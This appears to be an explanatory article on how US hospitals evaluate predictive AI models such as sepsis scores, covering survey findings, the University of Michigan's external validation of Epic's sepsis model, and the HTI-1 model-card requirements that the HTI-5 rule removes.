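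Nearly every hospital named someone accountable for its models, but about a fifth didn't know whether the models had been tested for bias. One reason may be that the survey usually goes to the IT department, and IT staff are the group that hospitals least often hold accountable. That can't fully explain the gap, because the "senior executive" option includes the chief information officer, who often answers the survey.

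"Committee" can also mean different things. Before the survey study, Nong interviewed data leaders at 13 academic medical centers. She told Tradeoffs that their processes ranged from a standing committee that reviewed every tool involving AI to a single person who decided what to use. Only four of the 13 described any consideration of equity. Academic centers tend to have more money and expertise than other hospitals, so practice elsewhere may be even weaker.

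### What counts as having evaluated a model

Two hospitals could both report in good faith that they evaluated "all models" for accuracy after doing very different amounts of work. For a sepsis score, one might run the model silently for six months, have clinicians review the charts, and compare the alerts with the confirmed cases. The other might look through 40 recent alerts and find most of them reasonable. The second check can't measure sensitivity because it leaves out septic patients who never triggered an alert.

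The result also depends on the alert threshold. A lower threshold catches more septic patients but sets off more false alarms, so a model that looks accurate at the threshold used in the test may perform quite differently at the one used on the wards.

Evaluating a model for bias takes more patients than evaluating it for accuracy, because the patients have to be split into groups. Suppose a small hospital tests its sepsis score on 30 Black patients without sepsis and gets 6 false alarms, a rate of 20%, compared with 10% among its white patients. If the true rate were 10% for both groups, chance alone would produce 6 or more false alarms about 7% of the time, so the hospital couldn't tell whether the score was biased. Even 3 false alarms, which would match the 10% rate among white patients, wouldn't rule out bias. With either result, the hospital could truthfully answer on the survey that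 it had evaluated "all models" for bias.

The form's wording, "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring", is just as broad. It covers both a single check a month after launch and a dashboard that someone reads every week.

According to MedTech Dive, Nong and colleagues cautioned that hospitals might also have overstated how much they evaluate their models because of concern about algorithmic bias.

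The survey also doesn't show whether a hospital's model passed its test or failed and stayed in use. Suppose a hospital tests its only model, finds that it misses half the septic patients and switches it off. By the next survey the hospital no longer uses predictive AI, so it drops out of the evaluation figures. If it had kept using the model, it would count among the hospitals that test all their models for accuracy.

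## Can hospitals test vendors' models, and what must vendors tell them?

About 80% of hospitals with predictive AI have models from their EHR vendor, which usually trained them on data from other hospitals' patients. A model that worked well at those hospitals can fail at a new one because the patients are different. For example, a sepsis score that relies on the white blood cell count may be inaccurate on a cancer ward, where chemotherapy lowers the count.

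Differences in record-keeping also matter. If doctors at the original hospitals ordered a lactate blood test only when they suspected sepsis, the model may have learned to treat the order itself as a warning sign. But the order carries no information about sepsis at a hospital that runs the test on every emergency department patient.

A model can keep the same sensitivity and specificity in a new hospital but be much less useful there if the disease is rarer. For example, a score might flag 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of patients without it. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have sepsis, it would give 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so nearly half the alerts would be correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 had sepsis, it would give 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones. About six in seven alerts would then be false, and nurses might stop responding to them.

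### What Michigan found when it tested Epic's sepsis model

The best-known test of a vendor's model at a hospital that didn't build it was of Epic's sepsis score. Epic developed the score from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of US hospitals went on to use it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 of their own patients' hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis.

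The main measure was the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the result at Michigan was 0.63.

At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only about 840 of those involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 septic patients. It flagged 183 septic patients whose clinicians had not given them antibiotics in time. An alert could have helped these patients most, but they made up only 7% of those with sepsis.

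Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures seems to come from the timing of the scores. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they added scores from up to three hours afterward, the result rose to 0.80. Clinicians have often begun treatment by then, so the model may have been detecting their orders instead of the disease. A hospital that included those later scores in its test would have concluded that the model performed as well as Epic reported.

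Epic said customers should tune the model to their hospital before using it, and objected that the researchers had not done so. In 2022 Epic released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own records before using it. The Michigan results come from the original model at one academic health system, so they don't show how well the current version works.

### Why hospitals don't test, and who could do it for them

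Michigan had researchers who could run such a test. Nong and colleagues suggested several reasons why other hospitals don't: testing costs money, nobody pays them to do it, many lack the technical staff, they underestimate the harm a model can do, and some believe testing isn't required. The AHA did not ask hospitals why they hadn't tested a model, so the survey can't show which of these reasons matter most.

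Some hospitals may test less because they lack money or staff. This would fit the finding that hospitals with high operating margins or self-developed models test more, though those hospitals also differ from the rest in other ways. Hospitals may also have no financial incentive to test, since a vendor's model may come with an EHR they already pay for, while testing takes extra staff time and brings in no revenue.

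No general federal rule requires a hospital to check the accuracy of the predictive models in its EHR. The closest is the HHS nondiscrimination rule under the Affordable Care Act. Since May 2025, it has required hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk that these tools discriminate. A hospital might reduce that risk by replacing a tool that uses race, without measuring the tool's error rates.

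Small hospitals also have too few patients to test a model precisely. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year would have 70 sepsis cases if 7% of admissions involved sepsis, as at Michigan. If the model caught a third of them, the margin of error on its sensitivity would be about 11 percentage points. The hospital could tell that the model is much worse than advertised, but not whether it got slightly worse after an update. Twenty such hospitals that pooled their data would have 1,400 cases and a margin of about 2.5 points.

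That is one argument for shared testing support, in which a university, a large health system or a public body runs the tests for many small hospitals. It would also spare each hospital from hiring its own data scientists. But an average over twenty hospitals can hide a failure at one of them, which local evaluation is meant to catch. A shared service would therefore have to give each hospital its own result too, with its wide margin of error. Gulamali and colleagues favor building up the hospitals' own capacity, which would also help with monitoring for changes in a model's performance.

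Another option is to make vendors more responsible for testing. A vendor has the engineers, knows how it built the model and can spread the cost of a test over hundreds of customers. But it also has a commercial interest in a good result, and the Michigan study shows that the result can depend heavily on technical choices such as which scores to count, so a hospital that relies on its vendor's tests needs to know how the vendor ran them.

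### What vendors have had to disclose since 2025

In January 2024 ONC published a rule, usually called HTI-1 after the series title "Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability", that required EHR vendors to give their customers this kind of information (ONC, 2024). ONC enforced it through its health IT certification program. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs, and more than 96% of hospitals use it, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

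The rule covered technology that supports decisions using models that "derive relationships from training data" to produce an output such as a prediction, classification or recommendation. This includes simple statistical risk scores as well as machine learning. Mintz explains that vendors did not have to include predictive models in their certified software, but those that did had to provide a set of facts about each model, which ONC called source attributes. People in the field often call this set of facts an AI model card.

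The requirement applied to models that the vendor supplied as part of its certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes. For other models, the software only had to have a place for the information. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), certain users had to be able to enter and revise this information, but the rule didn't require third-party companies or hospitals' own data scientists to provide it. This gap is large because about half of hospitals with predictive AI had third-party models in 2024 and about half had self-developed ones.

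There were 31 source attributes for predictive models. The regulation, reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), arranges them in nine groups. The table gives examples of what each group would mean for a sepsis score.

| Group of source attributes | What a hospital could learn about a sepsis score |
|---|---|
| Details and output | Who developed it, who funded it, and whether it gives a probability or a category |
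| Purpose | Which patients and staff it is for, and whether it is meant to inform a clinician's decision or replace it |
| Cautioned uses | Known risks and limits, such as a warning against using it for children |
| Development | Which patients the developer included in the training data, how representative they were, and whether race or age is an input |
| Fairness in development | How the developer tried to prevent or reduce bias |
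| External validation | Who tested it on data from elsewhere, in what setting and how |
| Measures of performance | Accuracy and fairness results in the developer's test data and in outside data |
| Ongoing maintenance | How and how often somebody checks its accuracy and fairness over time, including on local data |
| Updates | How often the developer updates it and corrects problems |

Vendors also had to manage the risks of the models they supplied, including risks to accuracy, fairness and patient safety, and publish a summary of how they did so. They had to keep the summary and the source attributes up to date.

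The rule set no minimum standard for accuracy or fairness. For external validation and some other attributes, a vendor could comply by indicating that the information was not available. A hospital could still learn from this that nobody had tested the model elsewhere, or at least that the vendor had no results to show. But even a complete card can't replace a local test. A card for Epic's original sepsis model could have accurately listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and Michigan would still have needed its own data to find that the AUC there was 0.63.

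HTI-1 placed duties on developers, not on hospitals. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* explains that the source attributes were meant to help organizations judge whether a model was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. The rule did not require hospitals to read this information or test a model.

The requirements began to apply on January 1, 2025, according to ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023). The hospital survey's published figures on testing are from 2023 and 2024, so they don't measure the cards' effect. Some vendors may have started sharing information in 2024 to prepare, but the growth in testing that year is not evidence that the rule worked.

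### Why ONC is removing the model cards

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the source attributes and the risk-management duty, less than a year after they began to apply. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on October 28, 2026. It takes effect on December 28, except for three amendments that take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, its audit office. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post critical of the change, gives December 28 as the end date for the model-card requirement, which will have applied for just under two years.

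Removing the model card requirements was a small part of a much larger deregulation. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ONC proposed removing 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria, but ultimately removed 14 and revised seven. ONC backed down on many of its other proposals but still removed the model card requirements. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists three connected removals: the display of source attributes, the risk-management requirement, and the duty to keep both up to date.

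ONC estimates that all the changes in the rule together would save $108.1 million a year, so this figure is not the cost of the model cards. Most headlines cite about $1.55 billion, which is what that annual saving would be worth today if it continued forever, at ONC's 7% discount rate.

Nonalgorithmic summarizes ONC's reasons for removing the cards: clinicians rarely opened them during patient care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reported that when ONC first proposed the change, it also argued that no public evidence showed that the transparency had led hospitals to test models on local data. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* adds that ONC cited the White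 House's policy of deregulating AI.

The argument about clinicians is probably true but doesn't settle much. A description of the training data is no use to a nurse who gets a sepsis alert, but it is useful to the people who decide whether to buy the model, switch it on or keep it. Nonalgorithmic reports that some commenters on the proposal made this point and that a large majority of comments opposed the removal. In 2024, two-thirds of hospitals with predictive AI told the AHA that a committee specifically for predictive AI was accountable for evaluating models, so many hospitals had an obvious reader for the cards. A count of clinicians' clicks doesn't show how many of these committees actually read the cards.

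The lack of evidence about local testing is also a weak reason, because the cards had been mandatory for less than a year at the time of the proposal. ONC helps fund the survey that measures local testing, and nobody appears to have published testing figures from 2025 or later, before the proposal or since. Missing evidence would count against the cards only if somebody had looked for an effect and had enough time to find one. Supporters also have no data showing that the cards led to more or better tests.

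The FDA and the nondiscrimination rule cover only part of what the cards did. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools in the EHR fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. This leaves the nondiscrimination rule as the main federal protection for those tools. That rule requires the hospital to find out whether a tool uses race, sex or age as an input, and the card was the simplest place to look for a vendor's model.

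ONC argues more broadly that fewer requirements will make it easier for new companies to certify their software, giving hospitals more products to choose from and developers more time for what customers need. This may be right for certification as a whole. For predictive models there is a trade-off, because hospitals will have more vendors to choose from but will find it harder to compare their models without standard descriptions.

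In a February 2026 letter, the California Department of Justice (2026) also objected, urging HHS to reconsider and calling the removal of the model cards a "step backwards for accountability".

Vendors have said fairly little about the model cards. On the day the rule was released, their trade group, the EHR Association (2026), said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations and dropped some proposals that worried its members. The group was still evaluating the rule and did not mention model cards, so its statement is no evidence that vendors considered them a particular burden.

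Vendors could still provide the cards under HTI-5, and those that have already written them could do so fairly cheaply. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals that want to be sure of getting the information write the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and ask for them again with each model update. A large health system may be able to insist on that, but a 25-bed independent hospital has much less bargaining power and is also less likely to have anyone who could test the model instead.

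### What the 2026 survey asks about this

The 2026 survey could show how much information hospitals had before the requirement ended. The American Hospital Association asks each hospital for what share of its AI tools it or its health system has information on "development, testing, and use". The question's examples are details of the training data, test results, and intended and out-of-scope uses, all of which vendors had to cover in the source attributes. Respondents answer separately for predictive models and generative AI, using the evaluation question's scale from "all models" to "none".

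The AHA also repeats the question about whether hospitals evaluate predictive models locally for accuracy and bias and monitor them after implementation. A parallel question covers generative AI and gives the usefulness of the generated text as its example of accuracy. Analysts will be able to check whether hospitals that have information about most of their predictive models also test most of them. If they do, the information may have made testing easier, or well-staffed hospitals may do more to both obtain information and test models.

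If the AHA keeps the question in 2027, comparing the two years would show roughly what happened when the requirement ended. The answers might change little at first, because hospitals can keep the cards they already have. The AHA also doesn't ask about vendors' models separately. A hospital with full cards for its EHR vendor's models and nothing on third-party models might answer "some models", and so might a hospital with full cards only for third-party models, although HTI-1 guaranteed only the EHR vendor's cards. Generative AI isn't a clean comparison group either, because HTI-1's definition included some generative tools that support decisions.
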